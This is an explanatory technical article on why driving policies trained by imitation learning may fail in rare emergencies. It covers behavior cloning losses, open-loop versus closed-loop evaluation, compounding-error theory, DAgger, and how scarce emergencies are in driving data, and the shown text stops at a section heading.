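# Why driving policies trained by imitation fail in rare emergencies

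## How a car learns to drive by copying, and how its failures are measured

Imitation learning trains a system to act as a demonstrator did in recorded examples. In driving research, the demonstrator is usually a human driver or, in simulation, a rule-based program that has the exact map and the position of every other car. The result is a policy, a learned function that takes in sensor readings and returns a driving action or a planned path. Such policies often handle routine roads well and rare emergencies badly, which suggests that copying may produce errors where they do the most harm. Judging whether it does takes some care, because training and the most common way of testing policies both average over thousands of uneventful moments.

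### One training example

Behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator observed. For example, at one moment in a recording, the front camera shows a car ahead whose brake lights have just come on, and the log gives a speed of 12 meters per second. The driver is holding the wheel straight (steering 0.00) and pressing the brake 40 percent of the way down (0.40). The network receives the image and the speed and might output steering 0.02 and brake 0.10. A loss function turns the gap between prediction and record into a single number, such as the sum of squared differences, which here is 0.02² + 0.30² = 0.0904. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the same input would give a brake value nearer to 0.40, and moves on to another moment.

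The figures here are invented, but the method is standard. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small policy for the CARLA driving simulator, trained on 236,882 short windows of this sort, about 3.3 hours of driving.

In general terms, let *o* stand for the observation, *a* for the demonstrator's action, *D* for the recordings, and π_θ(a | o) for the probability that a policy with weights θ assigns to action *a*. Behavior cloning looks for the weights that solve

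$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big]$$

Imitation training looks for the weights that make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible, on average over the recordings. Minimizing squared error is a special case. If the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width σ around a predicted action μ, the log-probability of a recorded action a is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so maximizing the log-probability minimizes the squared error. Some recent models output their plan as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does. Their developers train them by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the same objective with the sign reversed.

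Nothing in the formula refers to consequences. A brake value that is 0.30 too low adds 0.09 to the loss whether the car ahead is 60 meters away or 6. Every recorded moment also has the same weight, unless an engineer decides otherwise. Squared error has a quirk of its own. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed a parked van on the left and half on the right. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two, which points at the van. (A policy that assigns separate probabilities to several paths can avoid this.)

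### From ALVINN to planned paths

An end-to-end policy is a single trained system that maps sensor data to a planned path or to controls. The older modular design chains together separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a route around them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that an end-to-end policy can still have internal stages for detection and prediction, provided that training optimizes all of them together for the final plan.

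This approach goes back to 1988, when Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The van followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Chen and colleagues list the network among the early applications of behavior cloning, although this first version did not learn from a human driver. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the steering curvature that would bring the van back to the center of the road.

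The next version learned by copying a person. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on live camera images paired with a human driver's steering. After about five minutes, it could drive the van itself at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau also described a problem that remains in the field. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of a van recovering after it has strayed. To create such examples, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image in software, producing 14 extra views as if the van were out of position, and calculated the corrective steering for each.

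In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA revived the approach with a much larger network and about 72 hours of human driving. They trained the network to predict the steering command from a single camera frame by minimizing squared error, and they added shifted and rotated views for the same reason as Pomerleau. They also gave curves a larger share of the training data to counter a bias toward driving straight. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

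The 98 percent figure means one human takeover every five minutes if each takeover lasts six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator. It is almost no evidence of how the network would handle emergencies, since the network controlled only the steering and the team had kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane.

Later policies mostly output a planned path, a series of waypoints that a separate controller converts into steering and braking. UniAD and VAD, two research planners that appear in much of the testing literature, use images from cameras all around the car to plan waypoints for up to three seconds ahead. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes newer policies that borrow from language models and image generators.

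Many current systems also go beyond copying. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a two-stage recipe in which a policy learns basic driving skills by imitation and is then refined. The refinement can use a teacher's corrections, comparisons between better and worse paths, or reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for collisions. Among the recent examples in *Lao Siji* (2026), AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 use scores for planned paths as rewards, while RAD and AlpaGym let the policy drive through scenes reconstructed from camera recordings. *DriveZero* (2026) reverses the usual order by first training a teacher with reinforcement learning and then training a camera-based policy to copy it.

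So "trained by imitation" is a matter of degree, but imitation still seems to determine much of how the policy drives. In Yang and colleagues' general formula, refinement searches only near the imitation-trained weights, often with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. According to *OPTED* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning of end-to-end models at the scale that superhuman driving would require.

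### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a policy's plan with recorded driving without letting the plan move the car. The tester feeds in a recorded frame, measures how far the plan is from what the human did, and then feeds in the next recorded frame, whatever the plan was. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, in simulation or on the road, so its actions change what it receives next. Open-loop tests are cheap, safe and repeatable, but one problem is that they measure nearly the same thing as the training loss.

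Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in CARLA for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* and examined two closely. The two predicted steering about equally well on recorded driving. When they drove on their own, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One sign of the problem was a large, brief steering error that the second network had made during a turn in the recording. Such an error almost disappears when averaged over a long recording. It also has no consequences in the open-loop test, because the next frame comes from the demonstrator's car, which took the turn correctly. Across the better half of the 45 networks, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of successful trips had a magnitude of only 0.39.

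Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) report a starker case in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which scores planners from 0 to 100. One of their own planners was a small network that received the centerline of the intended lane and the car's recent motion, but no information about other vehicles. It scored 86 open-loop, the best result in their comparison, and between 50 and 54 closed-loop. In the paper's illustrated example, the network extrapolates its own small errors until the car leaves the road. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old, which follows a lane and keeps its distance, scored 38 open-loop and 76 to 77 closed-loop. It could lose open-loop points for choosing a drivable lane that the human had not chosen.

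In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven newer planners and found no significant relation between distance error and closed-loop score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest error of the seven but completed only 9.54 percent of its routes without an infraction.

Better open-loop scores exist. The NAVSIM benchmark checks whether a four-second plan would hit something or leave the road while the surrounding traffic moves as recorded. It ranked planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test did (0.90), but the comparison covered only eight planners. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 model variants in CARLA and found that no existing open-loop measure, including NAVSIM's, had a correlation with closed-loop driving above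 about 0.61.

A planner's closed-loop score can rise or fall a lot without any change in how the planner drives in emergencies. In Wang and colleagues' data, the collision component of the NAVSIM score was the weakest predictor of closed-loop results (0.45), and the component for progress along the route was the strongest (0.83). This is partly because all eight planners already scored above 97 out of 100 on collisions, and partly because the closed-loop test deducts points for driving too slowly.

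### Emergencies and unfamiliar situations

Driving has a long tail, meaning many kinds of situations that are each very rare but together cannot be ignored. Many of these, such as a street parade, are odd but harmless. An emergency is a rare situation in which a crash will follow unless the car promptly brakes or steers. A near-crash is an emergency in which a crash is narrowly avoided.

Ordinary test recordings contain few emergencies. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) note that nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, has no collisions, so they create emergencies by editing real scenes. They place another vehicle so that a crash will occur after about four seconds if the car holds its speed and steering, which gives testers a definition of an emergency that they can apply.

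Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters when it drives. The policy can cause the shift itself, when a small steering error takes the car to a part of the road where no demonstrator drove. The shift can also come from outside, as when a child runs out in front of a car that has made no errors. Pomerleau's shifted images help only with the first kind. Both kinds may end in a crash, and people often discuss them under one name, but they call for different data and possibly for different explanations.

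### Failure rate and share of harm

The suspicion that imitation fails where it matters most contains two claims. One is about the failure rate: a policy fails more often per emergency than per routine moment. The other is about the share of total harm: most of the damage and injury that the policy causes comes from emergencies. Over some stretch of driving, let *n* be the number of moments, *f* the fraction of them in which the policy fails, and *h* the average harm of one failure, with subscripts E for emergencies and R for routine driving. Then

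$$\text{expected harm} = n_E f_E h_E + n_R f_R h_R$$

The claim about failure rate is that f_E is larger than f_R. For emergencies to account for more harm as well, the whole emergency term must be larger than the whole routine term, which also depends on two other quantities.

A policy can fail at a far higher rate in emergencies and still do most of its harm in routine driving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million minutes of driving include 10 minutes of emergency. The policy fails in 3 of those 10 minutes, and in routine driving it fails once every 10,000 minutes. Its failure rate is 3,000 times higher in emergencies, yet it produces about 100 routine failures and only 3 emergency ones. If every failure did the same harm, emergencies would account for about 3 percent of the total. If an emergency failure did a hundred times the harm of a routine one (a collision at speed compared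 with a scraped curb), the share would be 75 percent. Emergencies could account for most of the harm even if the failure rates were equal, but each emergency failure would then have to do more than about 100,000 times the harm of a routine one.

A high failure rate in emergencies is also weak evidence against imitation in particular. Human drivers presumably crash more often per emergency than per minute of ordinary driving too, since an emergency is roughly a situation where a crash is likely. Comparing the policy with another driver, human or rule-based, in the same emergencies is more informative.

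Crashes can also be assigned to the wrong category. A policy that drifts across the center line of an empty road has failed at routine driving, but if a truck then comes around the bend, the crash will look like a failed emergency. Classifying the crash by the situation just before the policy's first error would assign it to routine driving, but not every data source allows this. Simulators do, and researchers can also use them to measure f_E directly, because a simulator's designers decide how many emergencies occur. For the same reason, n_E has to come from real roads, and nobody can calculate the share of harm without it.

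## What theory predicts about where the errors fall

An engineer who has trained a policy usually knows its average error over the recordings, but can infer very little from that average about the error in emergencies, which matters more.

### What an average leaves open

Count a frame as an error if the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's by more than some tolerance. Let *e* be the share of all frames that are errors and *p* the share that belong to emergencies, and write e_E and e_R for the error rates within emergencies and within routine driving. Then

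$$e = p\,e_E + (1-p)\,e_R \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_E \le \frac{e}{p}$$

because the routine term cannot be negative. Without further assumptions, this ceiling is all that a low average implies about emergencies. Suppose the average error is 1 percent and emergencies make up 0.03 percent of the frames (an assumed figure; measured ones depend on the data and on what counts as an emergency). The ceiling is then 0.01/0.0003, or about 3,300 percent. No error rate can exceed 100 percent anyway, so the bound is empty. It rules something out only once *e* falls below *p*. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 percent in emergencies, the engineer would need an average error of 0.003 percent, which is 30 wrong frames in a million.

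Two invented policies show what can hide under the average. Both face the same 1,000,000 frames, of which 300 are emergencies.

| | Routine errors (999,700 frames) | Emergency errors (300 frames) | All errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9,997 (1%) | 0 | 9,997 | 1.00% |
| Policy B | about 8,997 (0.9%) | 300 (100%) | about 9,297 | 0.93% |

Policy B gets every emergency wrong but has the lower average error, so a team that selects policies by average error will keep B. This would be true even if B's advantage in routine driving were much smaller than it is in the table. Failing all 300 emergencies adds only 0.03 percentage points to B's average error, so B would beat A with any routine error rate below about 0.97 percent.

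The losses used in training are finer measures than a count of errors, but rare emergencies still add little to the average loss. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a policy gives the demonstrator's braking a probability of only 1 percent, the loss on that frame is ln 100, or about 4.6. Over 300 such frames in a million, this adds 0.0014 to the average. The policy could offset that by raising the probability it gives the demonstrator's routine actions by a relative 0.14 percent or so.

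If each emergency frame counts four times, A wins instead, with 9,997 weighted errors against about 10,197. But someone has to find the 300 emergency frames first, and they contain few separate events. At 20 frames per second, they last 15 seconds in total, which might be five emergencies of three seconds each.

### Braking too late and too early

Distance from the demonstrator's action is also a poor measure of danger within a single emergency. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, point out that in emergency braking, a planned path that runs ahead of the human driver's may end in a collision with the car in front, while one that lags behind tends to be safe. Mean squared error penalizes both equally. If the human stopped 2 meters behind a stationary car, a plan that stops 3 meters further on hits the car, and one that stops 3 meters sooner leaves a gap of 5 meters, but the squared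 error at the final waypoint is 9 in both cases. They also describe a similar problem in overtaking, where a path can be so close to the human's that it incurs almost no loss, yet still leave the lane and hit something.

The rarity of emergencies can push a policy's errors toward braking too late, even though a symmetric loss alone would allow errors to fall evenly on both sides. Squared error rewards averaging, as it did with the parked van that half the drivers passed on each side. Suppose that, among moments that look alike to the policy, drivers coasted in 95 percent and pressed the brake to 0.80 in the other 5 percent. The brake value with the lowest expected loss is 0.04, barely a touch of the pedal, which is too low in every moment that called for braking. This happens only if the policy fails to tell the two kinds of moment apart. It can distinguish them if the brake lights ahead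 are visible and the network has learned to use them.

Bagnell (2015) points out in *An Invitation to Imitation* that the real goal in driving may be to avoid crashing rather than to match the teacher's actions. He suggests replacing the recorded action with an estimate of how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from each possible mistake. Ordinary recordings don't include these estimates. Shang and colleagues get a comparable signal from a simulator, which gives a planned path an overall score of zero if the collision component of the score is zero. They train the policy to prefer safe paths over unsafe ones that resemble the human's.

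### How one mistake leads to others

So far, every frame has come from the demonstrator's drive. Once the policy controls the car, a mistake also changes the frames that follow. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the drive's length.

The argument is short. Take a drive of *T* decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action at step *t*, measured on the demonstrator's drives, and let ε be its average over all steps. Up to its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε_t. After that, the car may be somewhere that no recording covers, and in the worst case every remaining decision costs 1. If J stands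 for the expected total cost of a drive, π for the policy and π* for the demonstrator, then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from how long the damage can last. Kieto's CARLA policy makes 20 decisions per second, or 1,200 in a one-minute drive. If it makes one mistake per 10,000 decisions and mistakes don't compound, it averages 0.12 mistakes in that minute. The bound allows 144 in one minute and 576 in two.

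A puzzle in Vodrahalli's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) illustrates how one mistake can lead to many more. At each step the learner sees a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons, and the right button depends on both the digit and the previous answer. A learner that has mastered the rule but presses the wrong button once will then be wrong at every step until a second slip puts it right. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for problems of this type. With 1,200 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, it gives about 67 expected mistakes.

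Small errors usually do less damage in driving, because a car that drifts a little can steer back. Bagnell notes that *T* should therefore stand for how long one mistake can go on causing others, which may be much less than the length of the drive. The effect can still be severe. In a racing game, a linear predictor matched human steering with small error on both the training data and new recordings, yet failed three or four times per lap. More training data did not fix this. Kieto's policy, by contrast, drove for hours without a collision on roads with no other traffic. An hour is 72,000 decisions, so the policy must have recovered from most of its small errors. The recordings may have helped, because they began with the car slightly off-center and so included some corrections.

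Compounding concerns the distribution shift that the policy itself causes. It may turn a routine error into an emergency, but it does not apply to emergencies with external causes.

### Asking the demonstrator about the policy's own mistakes

The natural remedy is to find out what the demonstrator would do in the situations the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

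1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive. For each state it reaches, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken. The action goes into the data but does not control the car.
3. Retrain on all the data collected so far, then return to step 2.

In Bagnell's racing game, DAgger soon cut failures to nearly zero per lap, using the same number of teacher examples as plain cloning.

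The improvement comes from measuring error on the policy's own drives. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a drive in which the policy makes all *T* decisions. Give the last decision to the demonstrator, then the last two, and so on until the demonstrator makes all of them. Each of these changes removes at most *u* times the policy's error rate at that step, so the total difference is at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the average error on states that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, roughly in proportion to *uT*, at least one of the policies trained along the way satisfies

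$$J(\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states visited across all *N* rounds, and O(1) does not grow with *T*. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*.

That condition is hard to meet in emergencies. At 12 meters per second and 20 decisions per second, braking one decision late uses up 0.6 meters of road, and the demonstrator can usually make up for that by braking a little harder. At the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash, the same delay makes the crash unavoidable for any demonstrator. Since *u* is a maximum over all the states the policy reaches, one such moment is enough to make it large. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), which proposes other corrections for this kind of distribution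 shift, relies on a similar condition and calls it "often a very strong requirement."

DAgger also does nothing to make emergencies more common when they come from outside. Children run out in front of the policy's car about as often as in front of the demonstrator's, so these events remain about as rare in the combined data as they were in the original recordings. And ε_N is an average, so dividing it by the share of emergencies gives the same kind of empty ceiling as before. (An imitator that can ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar is a different case, with guarantees of its own.)

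### When copying alone avoids the growth

The quadratic bound led many researchers to think of plain behavior cloning as inherently worse than interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the gap is smaller than it looked. They analyze cloning that maximizes the log-probability of the recorded actions, the same objective that most current policies use. Let *n* be the number of recorded drives, |Π| the number of candidate policies that training could select, and *R* the largest possible total cost of a drive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy satisfies

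$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The formula does not directly include the length of the drive. If only the final outcome counts, such as whether the car arrives, then *R* is fixed and a longer drive is no harder to imitate. If every decision can add a penalty of up to 1, then *R* equals *T* and the extra penalty grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

The proof counts whole drives instead of single decisions. Let *q* be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's actions at any point in a drive. The policy's drive and the demonstrator's are identical up to the first departure, so *q* is the same whichever of them is in control, and it can be estimated from recordings of the demonstrator alone. A drive with a departure is worse than the demonstrator's by at most *R*, and training on log-probability makes *q* shrink in proportion to 1/*n*,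 however long the drives are.

This holds only if the network uses the same weights at every time step, as nearly all driving networks do. The other two assumptions fit human driving less well.

One assumption is that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, but human drivers do not. Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator's actions vary and every decision can carry a penalty of up to 1, the number of recorded drives needed can again grow with *T*². They also prove that in the worst case, querying the demonstrator during training does not help. The growth is linear again if no single action can change the expected outcome by much. DAgger relies on a similar condition, which is less likely to hold in emergencies.

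The other assumption is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. Bagnell considers this kind of assumption "generally far too strict", and a human driver presumably responds to some things that the car's sensors miss. If even the best candidate differs from the demonstrator on a small share of decisions, an extra loss proportional to *R* times *T* can return. This may have happened in the racing game, where the linear predictor steered almost, but not exactly, like the human. Measuring the mismatch more strictly avoids the extra loss.

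Foster and colleagues also tested the effect of episode length in experiments. Varying it from 50 to 500 steps made little difference when they cloned the behavior of a simulated walking figure, and longer episodes helped slightly in an Atari game. In a toy driving task, where a car moves forward one square at a time and changes lanes to avoid obstacles, performance fell slightly as the road got longer. They attribute this to the longer task needing a more complex policy.

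None of this helps much with rare emergencies, because *q* is an average over drives. If a share *P* of drives contains an emergency, the chance of a departure on one of those drives can be as high as *q*/*P*. Foster and colleagues' bound on *q* then gives a ceiling of 8 log(|Π|/δ)/(*nP*), where *nP* is the expected number of recorded drives that contain an emergency. The ceiling is below 1, and therefore informative, only if that number is greater than 8 log(|Π|/δ). With only 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 79 drives. For a network the size of Kieto's, with 1.36 million weights stored as 32-bit numbers, it is about 240 million drives. Neural networks generalize far better than this kind of counting suggests, so 240 million is not an estimate of how much data a real system needs, but no realistic amount of driving data would make the guarantee informative for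 a network of this size.

### Steering is a continuous quantity

The proofs above all count how often the policy chooses exactly the demonstrator's action. This measure suits button presses but not a brake pedal, where an output of 0.4001 would count as a mistake if the demonstrator chose 0.4000. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which *n* perfect examples bring the average distance from the demonstrator's action down to about 1/*n*, while the expected rate of exact mismatches stays at 100 percent. Counting only deviations above a small tolerance does not fix the proofs, because smaller deviations can grow as the car moves.

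Simchowitz and colleagues show that an imitating policy's errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look safe. In the systems they study, the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both with the demonstrator in control and with no control at all. For some of these systems, every smooth policy whose randomness (if any) is the same in all states does badly in at least one version of the problem. Over T steps in control, its error is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error that a good learner could reach on the demonstrator's states, up to a fixed limit. For 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 131. The 1.05 comes from their construction and is not an estimate for cars.

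A policy cannot learn from the demonstrator's recordings how the system responds away from the demonstrator's path. In a one-dimensional example, let *x* be the car's distance from the path, and suppose that the next distance is either 1.05*x* or −1.05*x*, plus the policy's correction. The demonstrator never leaves the path, so the recordings would be the same in either case. Close to the path, a smooth policy's correction is roughly proportional to the distance, say *kx*. Choosing *k* = −1.05 removes the deviation if the sign is plus, but more than doubles it at every step if the sign is minus. No value of *k* keeps the growth below 5 percent per step in both cases. In this simplified system, deviations grow even without control. In the full proof, applying no control would be safe, but a policy that did so would not match the demonstrator.

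Plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator reliably corrects disturbances and the recorded states are spread widely enough in every direction. Pomerleau's shifted and rotated camera images from the early 1990s provided some of this spread.

The form of the policy also affects how errors grow. In simulations of one of the difficult systems, ordinary cloning with squared error got worse at controlling the system during training, even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Random control inputs did better than any of the learned policies. Errors did not grow exponentially for policies that carried out several predicted actions before taking a new observation. Driving planners also predict several seconds at a time, but a planner that replans at every frame uses only the start of each plan, so it may gain little from this.

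Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system may be unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in its errors. This could matter especially in emergencies. A car swerving at the limit of its tires' grip is much less tolerant of small steering errors than a car at moderate speed in its lane, and ordinary recordings contain few swerves from which a policy could learn how the car behaves at that limit. However, Simchowitz and colleagues did not model cars, and many emergencies call only for hard braking in a straight line.

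### From "may" to "must"

These results allow errors to be concentrated in emergencies, but none of them implies that they are. Each result either gives an upper bound on error or shows that a bad case exists. Policy A, which gets every emergency right, is as consistent with all of them as policy B is.

Predicting where the errors fall would require a further premise about what networks learn from a small number of examples. The obvious one is that error is higher in rarer situations, which Kieto's figures support weakly. Right turns made up about 5 percent of the training windows, and the policy's error on them was roughly twice its error on straight driving. But turns also involve larger steering movements, which leave more room for error however common turns are. We also can't infer the error on situations that make up 0.03 percent of the data from a doubling at 5 percent.

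There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Drivers vary a good deal in their speed on an open road and their position in the lane, so part of any policy's routine error is harmless disagreement with the person who happened to be driving. Nearly all drivers brake when the car ahead stops suddenly, so an emergency may in that respect be easier to copy than ordinary highway driving, provided that the policy recognizes it.

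A large network also may not be limited to policy A or policy B, because it may have enough capacity to fit both the 300 emergency frames and the 999,700 routine ones. If those 300 frames come from five emergencies, the harder problem is getting the policy to brake in a sixth. Whether it does depends on which features of the first five the network has learned to respond to.

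## How rare emergencies are in driving data, and what adding them does

A policy can learn about emergencies only from those in its recordings or from whatever engineers add. In 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo published a count that gives some idea of how rare emergencies are in driving data.

### What Waymo's filters found

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for unusual and difficult situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 percent of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total. Waymo used searches of this kind to build its released dataset of 4,021 short clips in 11 categories.

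| Category | What the search looked for |
|---|---|
| Construction | Road closures, workers directing traffic, abnormal road surfaces |
| Intersections | Turns with poor visibility or heavy traffic, other drivers breaking the rules, cable cars |
| Pedestrians | People who are hard to see or who behave unexpectedly |
| Cyclists | Groups of cyclists, or a cyclist losing control nearby |
| Multi-lane maneuvers | Freeway merges, passing a blocked vehicle, cars coming too close from the next lane |
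| Single-lane maneuvers | Overtaking on narrow roads, open car doors |
| Cut-ins | Vehicles crossing the car's path or pushing into its lane |
| Foreign object debris | Animals, boxes, broken glass, floods, roadside fires |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Spotlight | Hand-picked scenes, some of them found by searching for odd objects with Google's Gemini model |
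| Others | Anything that fits none of the above |

Much of this is rare but not an emergency. A driver has plenty of time to respond to a worker waving traffic through a construction zone, but not to a cyclist who falls in front of the car. The paper's breakdown by driving behavior doesn't separate emergencies from other rare events, because it groups hard braking and swerving with ordinary lane following under "moving straight."

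The 0.03 percent figure can also miss emergencies, because none of the listed criteria covers a car ahead braking hard, one of the most ordinary kinds. The true share could be lower or higher, but if it is anywhere near 0.03 percent, the e/p bound shows that a low average error still doesn't guarantee a low error in emergencies.

### Few recordings of narrow escapes

Near-crashes in driving recordings understate how often danger arises on the road, because careful drivers prevent some of them. If a driver slows down beside a row of parked cars and a child runs out, the log shows an ordinary stop. Had the same driver been going faster, it would have shown a near-crash. Liu and Feng (2024) similarly argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that as self-driving cars become safer, they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

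Recoveries from error are also scarce, as Pomerleau noted. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) notes that expert recordings also offer few comparisons with unsafe alternatives. A log may show a driver passing a cyclist with a meter to spare, but it doesn't show that passing half a meter closer would be much worse.

A policy may learn the wrong response from the emergencies that do get recorded. A surprised driver can brake late, or brake when steering would have worked better, and behavior cloning trains the policy to copy whatever the driver did. It is hard to say how common these bad examples are. In Waymo's clips, the driver is sometimes a person and sometimes the company's own software.

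### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contains them. Each training step adjusts the network's weights based on a random batch of examples. If emergencies make up 0.03 percent of frames and a batch has 1,000 frames, about three in four batches contain no emergency frames.

Their theorem puts a number on the problem. Let *Y* be the adjustment to one weight that a single random example suggests, let μ be its average, and let *p* be the probability that the example comes from an emergency. Write *B* for an indicator that is 1 in emergencies and 0 otherwise. The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the adjustments from routine examples average out to zero, so that the emergencies alone determine μ. The second is that adjustments are typically about the same size in emergencies as elsewhere, so that E[*Y*²*B*] = *p* E[*Y*²].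 Then an estimate that ignores routine examples has the same average as the ordinary one, and its variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(YB) = p\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2 \;\le\; p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2\big) = p\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

With *p* at 0.0003, the ordinary estimate has at least 3,300 times the variance, and would need a batch 3,300 times larger to be as precise. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth in rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ *p*, so the factor is just 1/*p*.

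For imitation learning, the two assumptions seem to fit opposite ends of training. Routine examples stop pulling the weights in any consistent direction only once the policy has mostly mastered routine driving. But adjustments of equal size are most plausible at the start, when the weights are still random, as Liu and Feng say. Later, a policy that handles routine driving well and emergencies badly should get larger adjustments from the emergencies, which makes the penalty smaller than 1/*p*. They say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, and most of each batch is still noise as far as emergencies are concerned.

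Giving emergency frames more weight would reduce the noise, but it may not be enough. Liu and Feng, discussing the related problem of recognizing rare objects, note that existing rebalancing methods handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, while imbalances in driving often exceed a million to one. They propose collecting or generating more rare events, building models that generalize better from few examples, and preventing dangerous situations from arising.

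### A tail that keeps producing new cases

The variance argument treats emergencies as a single class, and Liu and Feng say that the shape of the tail is not essential. The safety engineer Phil Koopman disagrees, arguing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driving's long, or "heavy," tail contains practically endless situations that are missing from the training data.

An invented example shows why the number of kinds of emergency could matter. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 emergencies, and that all kinds of emergency are equally common. If there are ten kinds, the recordings almost certainly include every one of them, and the company can give them as much weight in training as it likes. If there are 10,000 kinds, the next emergency has about a 90 percent chance of being a kind that the company has never recorded. Ten times as many recordings would lower that chance only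 to about 37 percent.

But whether a situation is a new kind depends on the learner. Many of Koopman's examples are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a pedestrian leaning on it, or a construction worker about to flip the sign to "slow." Fewer kinds of situation are new to a network that can combine what it has learned separately.

Some evidence suggests that networks can handle situations missing from their training data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted real driving into 23 types of scenario and removed two from the training data, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. With 50,000 training examples, the policy's plans for this type were further from the human driver's than its plans for similar types it had trained on,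 but with 2 million they were closer. The network presumably combined what it had learned from driving at highway speeds and from steering around obstacles at low speed. Steering around an obstacle in good time is much easier than handling an emergency, but the result suggests that unseen situations are not all equally unfamiliar to a network.

Koopman also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect means the car has encountered an edge case. That may be a useful attitude for a safety engineer, but it isn't evidence that errors are concentrated in rare situations, because it makes that true by definition.

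Retraining a policy on a known problem may not fix it. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects, but doesn't show, that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior hard to remove. As a fallback, the industry has cars ask a remote human for help. According to Koopman, the helper may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is too slow for an emergency that lasts four seconds.

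### More driving of the same kind

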